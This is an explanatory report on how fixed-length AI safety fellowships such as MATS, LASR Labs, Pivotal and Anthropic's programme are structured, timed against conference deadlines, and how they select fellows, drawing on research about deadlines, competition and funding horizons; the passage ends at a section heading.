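# How fixed-length AI safety fellowships produce research papers

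## How fixed-length safety fellowships are organised

An AI safety fellowship is a paid programme in which someone new to the field works on a research project with an experienced mentor for a fixed period, between nine weeks and about four months. By the end of the fellowship, or some time afterwards, the fellow should have written something other researchers can use, usually a paper and sometimes a report. AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Most of the work is technical and involves testing models, looking inside them or designing ways to monitor them. Several programmes also take people who study AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions around the technology.

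Of familiar arrangements, a fellowship is most like the start of a PhD. MATS, a programme based in Berkeley and London, compares applying to its mentors with applying to PhD supervisors. The resemblance is loose, because a fellow who picks a bad first question has only weeks to find a better one, while a doctoral student has years.

### Who takes part

Fellows bring time. MATS expects 40 hours a week from them and makes exceptions case by case. Their backgrounds vary a lot: LASR Labs, a London programme, has taken undergraduates, engineers with ten years at Google, and people with PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models and runs a fellowship of its own, asks for neither a PhD nor published papers. (Older MATS documents call fellows "scholars".)

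Mentors advise on a project but spend few hours on it. They come from AI companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, universities and government institutes. A mentor proposes or approves the project, meets the fellow about once a week, and answers questions in a chat channel between meetings. MATS requires at least one hour a week. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that works on the theory of neural networks, two or three hours is not unusual. One biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 cohort offered two half-hour meetings a week and warned applicants not to expect help debugging code. At the minimum rate, a mentor spends ten hours on a ten-week programme in which the fellow works four hundred, so the mentor has to choose which parts of the work to look at.

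Research managers fill part of that gap. They are programme staff who leave the science to the mentor and handle everything else around it. At MATS they meet most fellows and mentors every week, track progress, step in when a project stalls, and help with grant applications and deadlines. MATS says fellows can also ask them for productivity coaching, career advice and help with conference submissions. According to MATS's *Winter 2023*, the role dates from the winter 2022–23 cohort, when the programme first set up a "Scholar Support" team.

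MATS gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 while raising money for the 2026 programmes. Grants can fund the research as well as the people. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $2,321,550 for the winter 2024–25 cohort's projects. Anthropic pays for its own programme. It told applicants for its 2026 cohorts that recruitment is handled by Constellation, which also runs the fellows' Berkeley workspace.

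Fellows receive this money as a stipend and as compute, the computing time needed to run experiments on AI models. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, in technical streams, a compute budget of up to $16,000 a month, two and a half times the stipend. It also covers housing, meals and travel.

### How MATS grew

MATS, then called the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, began in late 2021 as a six-week work trial run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the only mentor. In the final phase, each participant wrote a clearer and longer version of an existing piece of work, usually a post on the Alignment Forum (a website where researchers in the field publish). Participants did not have to produce new research in this phase.

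For summer 2022, SERI (2022) planned a programme closer to the present design. Fellows would read part-time for four weeks, at about ten hours a week, and then do a two-week research sprint to test whether they and their mentors suited each other. "Assuming all goes well", they would go on to eight weeks of full-time research in Berkeley. A commenter on the announcement objected that students might give up a summer and lose their place after the sprint, which would deter cautious people from applying. The commenter thought several shorter trials with different mentors, like the lab rotations in some PhD programmes, would be safer. MATS now makes its offers before the programme starts, which resolves this concern in most streams.

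That summer cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. The following winter's cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors. By the summer of 2025, the eighth round, MATS (2025) counted 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and for the summer of 2026 MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. On these figures, the number of fellows per mentor falls from more than four to just over one. Each fellow does not necessarily get four times the attention, because many recent projects have two or more mentors, some of whom only drop in on meetings.

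MATS ran two cohorts a year until it added a third in autumn 2026, and it now has winter, summer and autumn rounds. The next winter round runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, and MATS has announced a summer round from 1 June to 20 August. These two rounds last about twelve weeks each, and the autumn round lasts ten.

### One cohort from application to extension

Applications for the autumn 2026 MATS cohort opened on 12 May and closed on 7 June. MATS tested and interviewed applicants over the summer and scheduled its decisions for late July and early August. The cohort finished on 4 December. Successful applicants join a stream, which consists of one mentor, or a group of mentors with a shared research agenda, and the fellows who work with them. Streams are grouped into seven broad tracks, including empirical research, theory, policy and governance, and biosecurity.

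Work began on 28 September, and fellows first needed a research question. How a fellow gets one depends on the stream. In a stream that builds tests of how well AI systems defend computer networks, the mentors set the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. In a biodefence stream, each fellow gets a short list of projects and discusses it with a mentor. Another biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose nearly anything in the area, subject to a veto, and try several ideas in the first week before choosing one.

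The Anthropic stream has the most elaborate procedure. It opens with a session in which researchers pitch projects. In the summer of 2026, dozens of researchers from several organisations did so. Fellows then have about a week to try out the ideas that interest them, mostly by looking for reasons they will fail, and submit their preferences. Projects begin in week two, and the researcher who pitched each project becomes its primary mentor and has the final say on its main milestones. This is fairly close to the rotations that the commenter asked for in 2022, but it takes only a few days.

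After that, a typical week includes a mentor meeting, a check-in with the research manager, and two or three seminars or workshops. On some projects, the fellows also meet briefly among themselves every day.

Each fellow writes a research plan by the middle of the programme. MATS asks fellows to set out the threat model (the specific way in which AI might do harm), the theory of change (how the project would make that harm less likely) and the deliverables. In a ten-week cohort the plan is due around week five, which leaves about five weeks to carry out most of it.

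The main phase ends with a symposium for people from the AI safety community. MATS held its summer 2025 cohort's symposium on 22 August. Every fellow contributed to a poster session, and ten teams gave talks. MATS had invited these teams to speak based on their mid-programme research plans.

The extension starts about two weeks later, and most fellows who apply get in. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the main-phase milestones. Fellows don't need a finished paper. The extension lasts six months by default, and fellows can apply for six more. They work with much more autonomy in this period, either from the same offices or remotely. Under the autumn cohort's terms, they get $7,680 a month for living costs and $8,000 a month for compute.

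### Other designs

LASR Labs puts three or four people on each project. In week 0, participants study and criticise a handful of candidate projects and state their preferences, and LASR sorts them into teams. Each team spends the other twelve weeks writing and submitting one paper. Pivotal, which works from the same shared office in London, is more like a smaller MATS. It takes about 25 fellows at a time. Each has an outside mentor, and a research manager helps narrow the research question to fit the time available. Pivotal's cohorts up to 2026 lasted nine weeks, but the call tobias h posted for the cohort starting on 18 January 2027 offers fifteen.

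Anthropic, by contrast, has shortened its programme. It lasted six months when it launched in December 2024, with places for 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part.

Governance fellowships give fellows more say in what they research. GovAI, a research organisation that advises decision-makers on AI policy, runs a three-month fellowship, the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. Fellows spend two weeks reading around the field before they settle on their own proposal, with advice from a supervisor.

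| Programme | Length of main phase | Team size | Who picks the question | Expected output | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | One fellow, sometimes two or more from a stream | Depends on the stream: mentor assigns, mentor offers a list, or fellow proposes | Research plan at the midpoint, then a poster or talk | 6 to 12 months |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Three or four | Participants rank projects; LASR matches them | A submitted paper | None announced |
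| Pivotal | 9 weeks to 2026, 15 from January 2027 | One fellow | Fellow and mentor together | Paper or report | Up to 6 months for strong projects |
| Anthropic | 4 months | Not fixed; pairs are common | Mentors pitch; fellows choose and shape | A public output such as a paper | Possible |
| GovAI | 3 months | One fellow | Fellow, with a supervisor's input | Report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post | None announced |

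MATS and LASR can put similar amounts of labour into a paper, despite their differences in the table. A LASR team of three or four working for twelve weeks puts in 36 to 48 person-weeks. A MATS fellow who works alone for twelve weeks and then takes a six-month extension has 38. Adding people is not equivalent to adding months, though. Four people can run four experiments at once, but they can't do much to speed up a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. Some MATS fellows also spend part of their extension on a second paper, which leaves less time for the first.

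### Kinds of paper, and how long review takes

LASR counts preprints, workshop papers and conference papers as submitted papers, although they receive quite different amounts of review.

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post on a public server before peer review, or without it. Moderators check that it looks like a scholarly paper and is in the right category, which usually takes a few days at most. Nobody assesses whether the results are valid.

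A workshop is a small event, typically a day long, attached to a large conference. Workshop papers are usually shorter than conference papers and often report unfinished work. Reviewers scrutinise them fairly lightly, and the organisers tend to decide which to accept about a month after the submission deadline.

Conference papers are the most respected. In machine learning, the main conferences (chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) have the standing that leading journals have in other sciences. Several reviewers read the full manuscript, the authors reply to them, and a more senior researcher recommends a decision. The process takes three to four months. NeurIPS 2025, for example, closed submissions in mid-May and announced its decisions in September. It rejected about three-quarters of submissions, and authors who try the next conference wait another three or four months. Journals, which matter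 more to governance fellows, are often slower still. In programme descriptions, "published at NeurIPS" can refer to the main conference or to one of its workshops.

The length of the main phase is therefore a poor guide to how long a paper takes. Some of the thinking happens before it, since a mentor who pitches a project in the first week has already partly worked out the question. Much of the work also happens afterwards, and MATS estimates that about 60% of all the time fellows spend in its programme falls in the extension. For example, if three-quarters of a cohort stay on for six months after a twelve-week main phase, the average fellow spends twelve weeks in the main phase and nineteen or twenty in the extension. With a ten-week main phase, the extension's share is larger.

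Mentors plan for fellows to finish papers after the main phase. In the stream of Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), fellows use the extension to finish their paper and sometimes to publish another, according to the call *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*. Fellows in the Anthropic stream frequently get funding and mentorship after the main phase to complete their project. LASR is the clearest exception, since its teams submit within the thirteen weeks. But a team that submits to a major conference in the last week will have broken up months before the reviewers reach a decision.

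## Setting the length and the deadlines

An organiser planning a fellowship decides how many weeks to pay for, what fellows hand in along the way, and how the programme ends. The ending constrains the other two choices. If the programme ends with a presentation to colleagues, as MATS does, the organiser can pick a date that suits the staff and mentors, and fellows can still present partial results. If it ends with a conference submission, the organiser has to plan the schedule backwards from the conference's deadline.

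The length also depends on how many rounds fit into a year. MATS added its ten-week autumn round to expand capacity. A twelve-week round starting on the same date would have ended on 18 December, and the next round was due to begin on 19 January. The calendar alone could explain why the round lasted ten weeks instead of twelve.

Ten weeks can feel short to the people doing the research. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, fellows who stayed on after a ten-week main phase generally felt they had only just started to build momentum. These fellows had chosen to continue, though, and those who had finished or lost interest might have answered differently.

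### Which conferences one cohort can reach

The main phase of the autumn 2026 MATS cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December. ICLR closed submissions for its 2027 conference on 25 September, three days before the fellows started, and NeurIPS had closed in May. ICML lists 22 January 2027 as its deadline for full papers, seven weeks after the main phase ended. Fellows in this cohort therefore could not submit work from the main phase to any of the three conferences before the phase ended.

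Workshops offer more deadlines, but they did not help this cohort either. Each workshop sets its own deadline, usually near the date its parent conference suggests. ICLR suggests 1 February for its 2027 workshops. ICML suggested 24 April for its 2026 workshops, which is a rough guide to the date for its next round.

| Submission | Deadline | Position relative to the autumn cohort |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main conference | 6 May 2026 | Almost 21 weeks before the start |
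| NeurIPS 2026, workshops | 29 August 2026 (suggested) | About 4 weeks before the start |
| ICLR 2027, main conference | 25 September 2026 | 3 days before the start |
| ICML 2027, main conference | 22 January 2027 | 7 weeks after the end |
| ICLR 2027, workshops | 1 February 2027 (suggested) | About 8 weeks after the end |
| ICML 2027, workshops | Late April 2027, if the 2026 pattern holds | About 20 weeks after the end |
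| NeurIPS 2027, main conference | Early May 2027, if the 2026 pattern holds | About 22 weeks after the end |

The first realistic target is ICML, but the deadline is tight. After the two-week gap before the MATS extension, fellows have roughly five funded weeks until the deadline, with Christmas in the middle. Authors must also submit an abstract by 14 January, so they need to know by then what the paper claims. Fellows who do not get an extension would have to finish in their own time. The NeurIPS deadline in May is more comfortable, at about 31 weeks after the programme starts.

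The other MATS rounds fit the calendar similarly. The winter 2027 round starts three days before the ICML deadline and ends just under four weeks before the likely NeurIPS deadline. The summer 2027 round ends on 20 August, about five weeks before the ICLR deadline if that stays in late September. Whether or not MATS planned it, each of its three rounds ends about four to seven weeks before a major deadline. That gives fellows a reasonable amount of time to finish a paper if they already have the main result, but not if they still need to find it.

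LASR Labs has to match its dates more closely to a conference deadline, because its teams submit before they disband. *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026) gave the summer 2026 dates as 20 July to 16 October, which put the ICLR deadline in the tenth of thirteen weeks. A team could submit and then spend the remaining weeks correcting the paper and tidying its code. But ICLR's reviews came out on 5 November, almost three weeks after the programme ended, and authors had until 18 November to discuss them. Former members had to find time for any extra experiment a reviewer wanted.

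The next LASR round is harder to fit around conference deadlines. It runs from 11 January to 9 April 2027, so the ICML deadline comes at the end of the second week, when teams have barely formed. The suggested ICLR workshop date is ten days later. After that, none of the three conferences is likely to have a deadline before the programme ends. A team can still post a preprint by 9 April, but the organiser has to set that date and convince teams to treat it as a real deadline.

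Fellows who aim for a conference rather than an internal presentation also risk leaving a weak paper on the public record. ICLR keeps every submission public with the authors' names attached, even if reviewers reject it or the authors withdraw it. Its organisers tell first-time submitters who are unsure whether they have done enough work, or whether everything in the paper is correct, to keep working and submit the next year. They ask experienced authors for "your slow science". A newcomer who submits in week ten because the programme ends in week thirteen may be going against this advice.

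### Deadlines and procrastination

The best studies of whether time limits speed up research come from outside AI safety. Some concern deadlines, while others concern races or funding horizons. A deadline is a date when work is due, regardless of what others are doing. A race may have no set date, but whoever finishes first gets most of the credit. A funding horizon is how long someone can work before a funder decides whether to keep paying. A fellow may face all three at once, with a poster due in week twelve, another lab working on the same idea, and a stipend that also ends in week twelve. These pressures affect the work differently, so evidence about one may not apply to the others.

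The simplest case for deadlines is that people put things off. The standard evidence comes from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). In its first main study, 99 professionals on a semester-long course at MIT each had to write three short papers. One section of the course had fixed, evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other section chose their own deadlines at the start and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day it was late.

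Early deadlines brought no advantage, so a student with perfect self-control would have chosen the last day for everything, but only 27% did. The section with fixed deadlines still earned higher grades, averaging 88.76 against 85.67. The gap was much smaller when Ariely and Wertenbroch compared that section with only those students who had spaced their own deadlines evenly. They concluded that the spacing mattered more than who set the deadlines. But they had assigned whole sections, not individual students, to each arrangement, so some other difference between the two groups of about fifty people could have produced the result.

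Their second study did assign people at random. Sixty students proofread three texts of computer-generated postmodern prose, each containing 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. Some had a deadline every seven days, some a single deadline after three weeks, and some set their own. Students with weekly deadlines found the most errors and were the least late, while those with only the final deadline did worst.

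This result did not replicate. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026), published in the same journal as the original, repeated the proofreading study and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect. According to the replication's 2024 manuscript, the team registered its hypotheses in advance, recruited 120 students, put 40 in each group and doubled the payments.

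The team tested for differences between the groups using the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation among people within them. A value of about 3.07 or more would have counted as significant. The replication produced 0.21 for errors found, 1.12 for days late and 0.79 for earnings, compared with 19.08, 13.95 and 25.62 in the original data.

The original data also look odd, which makes the replication easier to believe. All 60 original participants submitted all three texts, while 51 of the 120 in the replication never submitted even the first. One would also expect a person who finds many errors in one text to find many in the next. The correlations between texts were all above 0.8 in the replication, but mostly weak and sometimes negative in the original.

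The replication team chose a sample size that could detect an effect as large as the original one, so it could have missed a small benefit. Proofreading meaningless text for small payments is also very different from full-time research. A fellow who works among colleagues and sees a mentor every week has fewer chances to procrastinate, and so has less to gain from a deadline that prevents it. Still, an organiser who spaces milestones evenly because research recommends it is relying on a finding that did not replicate.

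The replication team also cites two experiments in which deadlines did harm. In a 2020 study, Bisin and Hyndman gave people tasks that paid only if completed, and they accepted no late submissions. Participants with deadlines did worse, apparently because they put off starting and then found the task harder than expected. In a 2011 study by Burger and colleagues, people with intermediate targets did worse than people with only a final goal. Conferences also refuse late submissions, but an author who runs short of time can usually submit a thinner paper, so a conference deadline is more likely to lower a paper's quality than to prevent its submission.

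### Cutting the scope and finishing together

Deadlines might also help by forcing fellows to choose what to work on. A fellow with twelve weeks may drop a third dataset in week four, whereas a doctoral student might keep it for a year. For people who already work full-time, this seems a more plausible benefit than reducing procrastination, but the proofreading studies can't test it because every participant had the same three texts and couldn't choose a better or smaller task.

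Research on time pressure and creativity is somewhat more relevant. For *Time Pressure and Creativity in Organizations* (2002), Teresa Amabile and colleagues collected daily questionnaires from 177 employees working on projects in seven American companies. Employees showed less creative thinking on days when they felt more time pressure, and also on the days that followed. The researchers did not assign the pressure, so trouble on a project could have caused both the pressure and the lack of ideas. The participants were also professionals, not newcomers learning to do research.

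If the pattern holds for fellows, pressure does the most harm in the first weeks, while they are still deciding what to study. Later, they often need to finish experiments more than they need new ideas. That would be a reason to keep the opening weeks fairly loose and tighten the schedule once fellows have chosen a question, although no study cited here has tested that sequence.

A common end date may also make it easier for people to work together. When forty people need posters in the same week, staff can run one workshop on making them, fellows can read each other's drafts, and outside researchers have a reason to come and see the work. Members of a team of three or four can also stop adding things at the same time. The participants in the deadline experiments worked alone, so the experiments did not test these benefits, and the case for a common end date rests on what programmes do and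 on common sense.

### Races against other researchers

Competition can also make people work faster but less well, and the evidence for this is much stronger. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when scientists collected their data and when they deposited the finished structure. It also contains technical measures of quality that do not depend on a reviewer's opinion of the topic, such as how closely the structure fits the experimental data.

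Hill and Stein took 20,434 newly solved structures and estimated how important each one would have looked beforehand, from details such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this ranking with structures at the 10th. The higher-ranked structures were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished these structures more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

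Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecules, in case important proteins are harder to solve, and the link between importance and poor quality changed little. The link was weaker among structural-genomics groups, which had less reason to race. These groups receive federal money to deposit a wide variety of structures and publish only about 20% of them in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers from several sciences responded to stronger competition with faster work and fewer quality checks.

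Other scientists eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. This usually required a whole new experiment, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that such improvements have cost $2.3 to $6.6 billion in total since 1971.

In Hill and Stein's model, scientists choose when to stop, weighing the benefit of another week's work against the risk that a rival publishes during that week. A fellow whose poster is due in week twelve gains nothing by finishing it in week nine, so the 0.7 standard deviations do not measure the effect of a twelve-week limit. The finding does apply to a fellow on a crowded topic, who has less time for checking because of both the race and the deadline. The projects that look most important in a pitch session may well be the crowded ones.

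Losing a race to publish does less harm than people fear, at least in structural biology. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), an earlier study by Hill and Stein, found that the winners received more attention but not all of it, and that teams that came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish. This offers some comfort to a fellow who sees a similar preprint in week eight, but a second structure of a protein is a useful check on the first, and a reviewer may see less value in a second paper about the same behaviour in a language model.

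### How long the money lasts

A researcher who must soon persuade a funder to renew a grant has a reason to avoid projects that might fail. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested this in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by comparing two groups of academic life scientists. Investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had five-year appointments, much freedom to change direction, and a funder that tolerated early failure. The others relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health, which typically ran for three to five years, covered a project defined in advance, and were harder to renew after a failure.

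Azoulay and colleagues couldn't assign funding at random, so they compared the Howard Hughes scientists with others who had won prizes early in their careers. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the Howard Hughes group and measured how each person's output changed over time. They estimated that the Howard Hughes appointments increased the number of papers by 39% and the number in the top 1% for citations by 96%. The Howard Hughes scientists also published more papers that flopped, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

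The study can't isolate the effect of time, because the two kinds of funding also differed in how much freedom they gave scientists and how far they tolerated failure. Even the shorter funding lasted years, and the scientists already had strong records, so the study doesn't show whether ten weeks is worse than fifteen. It does give organisers a reason to pay attention to how a programme decides on renewals.

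Many MATS fellows effectively have both the main phase and the extension to do their research. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* puts the acceptance rate among recent extension applicants at about 80%. But fellows don't know in week one whether they will be accepted, so those who are nervous about it have a reason to choose a question that will produce respectable results before the extension decision, even if a riskier one would be worth more after eight months.

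### Choosing a length and spacing the milestones

No study cited here compares a ten-week fellowship with a twelve- or fifteen-week one, so advice on length must rely on practice and the calendar. Ten weeks looks workable if most fellows can continue afterwards and the programme requires only a plan and a presentation. A programme that requires a submitted paper and offers no extension needs longer. LASR's thirteen weeks are enough for a team that starts from a set of candidate projects. A newcomer working alone and starting without a research question would probably need more than thirteen weeks to do the same.

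If a programme must end with a conference paper, the organiser should generally choose the conference first and set the start date so that the deadline falls two or three weeks before the programme ends, as ICLR's did for LASR in the summer of 2026. Before the team breaks up, it also helps to agree who will answer the reviewers. If the dates don't fit, a preprint with an internal deadline is better than a rushed submission, and ICLR's advice to newcomers supports waiting.

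Little evidence supports spacing milestones evenly to keep people working. A better reason to have milestones, drawn from practice, is that they give the mentor and fellow set times to decide whether to continue, shrink or drop the project. These decisions are more useful early, while there is still time to act on them. A twelve-week programme could reasonably schedule a one-page statement of the question for the end of week two, a full plan for week four or five, and a rough draft with its main figures for week nine, leaving the last three weeks for checking, writing and the presentation. These timings are a matter of judgment, and a theory project may need different ones.

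The intermediate deadlines should be soft. Bisin and Hyndman's experiment gives some support for this, since participants misjudged how hard the task was and lost everything by finishing late. A fellow who misses the week-five plan because the first experiment failed has learned something, and talking with the mentor is more useful than a penalty.

Hill and Stein's work supports making sure that deadlines don't reduce how carefully results are checked. In the first half of the programme, the mentor and fellow can write down which results they will rerun and which simpler explanations they will rule out before making anything public. If time runs short, they can cut an experiment from the paper and still check the rest. The research on funding horizons gives weaker, indirect support for telling fellows in the first week how the extension decision works, and for not holding a failed first idea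 against fellows who ran their project well.

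## Choosing the people and the question

By the third week of a twelve-week programme, organisers have usually chosen the mentors and fellows, and most fellows have a research question. A mistake in any of these choices is hard to correct later. In each case, someone with little time decides which people or ideas to spend it on.

### What mentors offer

Selection begins with the mentors, because fellows can only work on questions that a mentor is willing to supervise. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS had advisers rate the researchers who applied to mentor, then chose some of them based on their ratings and the variety they would add. Of about 86 mentor applicants, 24 worked on interpretability, 18 on oversight and control (supervising AI systems that may not cooperate) and 14 on evaluations (testing what models can do and tend to do). The rest worked on governance or the theory of agents.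 After its previous winter cohort, MATS had decided that interpretability took up too much of its portfolio and that it should support more governance mentors.

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) compares what four programmes offer. Garg collected the public lists of projects and mentor streams at MATS, Pivotal, SPAR (a part-time programme run mostly online) and AI Safety Camp (which forms online teams around proposed projects), and labelled each entry by research theme. Garg treats each listed project as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth a newcomer's time.

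This count describes what mentors advertise, which can differ from what fellows end up doing. The entries also vary in size. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, while the whole Anthropic stream at MATS is a single entry that covers AI control, model internals, security and several other areas. Many projects also belong to more than one theme. SPAR files one project, on detecting harmful intent from a model's internal activity, under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability (the detailed study of a model's internal workings). A theme's share of the entries is therefore a poor estimate of its share of fellows' working hours.

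### A five-week trial

Neel Nanda's stream has the most demanding admission process at MATS. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they choose. They then send Nanda a write-up, and can spend up to two more hours on a summary. Nanda looks for a clear hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and a result he did not already know. He encourages the use of language models for code and prose, because he wants to see how well applicants would work with the tools they would have as researchers.

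About 32 applicants go on to a paid, five-week online exploration phase. They spend the first three weeks part-time, reading and trying small projects that take a few days each. For the last two weeks they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda admits about eight people to the twelve-week main phase, based largely on their sprint projects. According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), applications for that round closed on 23 December, the exploration phase ran from 2 February to 6 March, and the main phase began in June.

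Choosing eight people this way takes a lot of labour. At 40 hours a week, 32 people put 2,560 hours into the sprint alone. The eight who get in then work 3,840 hours in total in the main phase, so the sprint takes two-thirds as much labour as the research that follows. It lets Nanda see how candidates choose a problem, respond when an experiment fails and work with a partner, none of which a CV shows reliably.

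The trial also burdens the 24 or so people who do not get in. Nanda warns that some find the competition very stressful, and that people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time for it. SERI's 2022 plan drew a similar objection, because students might have given up a summer and then lost their place after a sprint. Nanda's trial is easier on candidates because they know the odds, receive a stipend and can stay at home.

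In the summer 2025 round, Nanda helped eight to ten of the people he turned down write papers from their sprint projects, and five found other MATS mentors through the trial. According to MATS, Arthur Conmy, a former Nanda fellow who runs his own stream, also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda does not take.

A two-week sprint tests people best when a small experiment can produce a result in that time, as in much interpretability work. A governance project that depends on interviewing officials can't produce a result that quickly, so a mentor in that field would learn more from a writing sample.

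### Central admissions at MATS

Most applicants to MATS go through a more conventional process. For the winter 2026 cohort, people still applied separately to each stream that interested them, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. MATS says it introduced a shared review for summer 2026 and shortened the first form so that most people finished it in one or two hours.

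Selection for the winter 2027 cohort has three stages. Applicants first choose their tracks, write two answers of about 200 to 600 words, and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Empirical-track applicants who pass then take one or two longer tests, covering research taste (judgment about which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing) and technical skill. The coding test takes three to five hours.

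Successful applicants then apply to particular streams. Mentors read these applications, often hold interviews or set further tasks, and rank the people they want. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to make each applicant at most one offer.

The most detailed figures on this process come from *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis dated 10 May 2026. It names no author or organisation, so its figures deserve less trust than MATS's own. It covers the summer 2026 round, for which about 2,200 people applied. Around 600 reached the mentors, about 120 (5.5% of applicants) received offers, and another 63 went on a waiting list. *Stream–applicant matching*, another part of the analysis, reports that 108 people accepted.

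On these figures, the central stages removed about 1,600 people before any mentor read their applications. A language model graded the first screen and then scored the remaining applicants against written criteria. Applicants may not use language models themselves unless a particular test allows it.

In the empirical track, the central score came from a formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

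Technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). The formula also reduced the research-skills score of applicants whose experience was outside the areas they had applied to. Directly relevant experience counted in full, experience in a neighbouring area at 85%, and experience in a distant one at 60%. On a ten-point scale, a physicist's research-skills score could fall from 8 to 4.8, losing 1.6 points overall compared with an equally skilled applicant from within the field. This works against the programme's aim of finding people whom other routes overlook, though it may be sensible when fellows have twelve weeks.

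### How well applications predict performance

The central score predicts which applicants mentors will want, with an AUC of 0.82 across the whole pool and 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant ranked by at least one stream has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant ranked by none. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1.

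But this only shows agreement with the mentors' choices, and mentors can choose badly. A better test is whether application data predict how mentors rate fellows after working with them. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested this on three earlier cohorts. The outcome was the average of mentors' ratings for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission.

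| Cohort | Fellows in the calculation | Share of the variation in ratings that application data explained |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 34% |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 26% |

The author summarises this as less than 25%, which does not match two of the three cohorts. These percentages probably overstate how well applications predict performance, because a formula fitted to a few dozen people will match some of their differences by chance. With 57 people and three to five pieces of application data, random data would explain 5% to 9% of the differences on average, so the 8% for winter 2024–25 is about what chance would produce. The standard correction lowers the figure for summer 2025 to about 25% and the figure for winter 2026 to between 12% and 15%, assuming seven to nine pieces of data.

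Coding tests did worst. After its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS had planned to screen more applicants for software engineering. The analysis covers one such test, made by CodeSignal, over three cohorts. The test predicted admission fairly well (AUC between 0.70 and 0.78), but its correlation with mentors' later ratings was about zero. The author recommended dropping it or giving it less weight.

Coding ability could still matter a great deal. Mentors rate only the people who got in, which leaves out those who would have struggled. If everyone admitted codes well enough, the remaining differences may not affect their research. So the result supports treating high and very high scores alike, but not admitting someone who cannot program.

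The ratings are also a crude measure. In the analysis, mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to do so on all four, which suggests that they mostly recorded a general impression. The average rating was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts. The fellows may have been equally good each time, or mentors may have rated them relative to others in their cohort.

An applicant's publication record was the most consistently useful signal. According to *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, reviewers' scores for it helped predict both mentors' ratings and later publications. The link to later publications is unsurprising, since people who have published before tend to publish again with or without a fellowship. References from people at AI safety organisations helped applicants get ranked, but added only a little to predictions of their performance. A programme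 that relies heavily on such references will favour people who already know someone in the field.

Similar problems appear in medicine. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied students in MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research. No measure from the application, alone or combined with the others, predicted how students performed in the programme or how much research they did later, even when the researchers compared the top fifth of students with the bottom fifth. These students had also passed a demanding selection process, so the study can't show whether the measures would have predicted the performance of people who were never admitted.

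This suggests that organisers should use applications mainly to rule out people who are clearly not ready, and put little effort into ranking the best ones. The unsigned analysis reaches a similar conclusion and describes fine distinctions within the top fifth as largely guesswork. Work samples closer to real research might do better. In the summer 2026 round, about 394 of the 600 people at mentor review took a research-taste test, according to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* But that analysis could not compare the results with performance, because the fellows had not yet started work.

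A mentor can also select for whatever would take longest to teach. Conmy told applicants that he weighs speed heavily because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch. Similarly, in Nanda's view, research taste takes years to learn because researchers often wait a long time to find out whether a choice was good, but an experienced mentor can apply it to someone else's project in minutes. A fellow who works quickly and reports results honestly can therefore rely largely on the mentor's taste during a twelve-week fellowship.

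Theory streams need different skills. Abram Demski, who studies the conditions under which people could justifiably trust AI systems, told applicants that fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. By that rule, someone moderately good at both fits better than someone who is outstanding at one but has almost no skill in the other.

### Three ways to settle on a question

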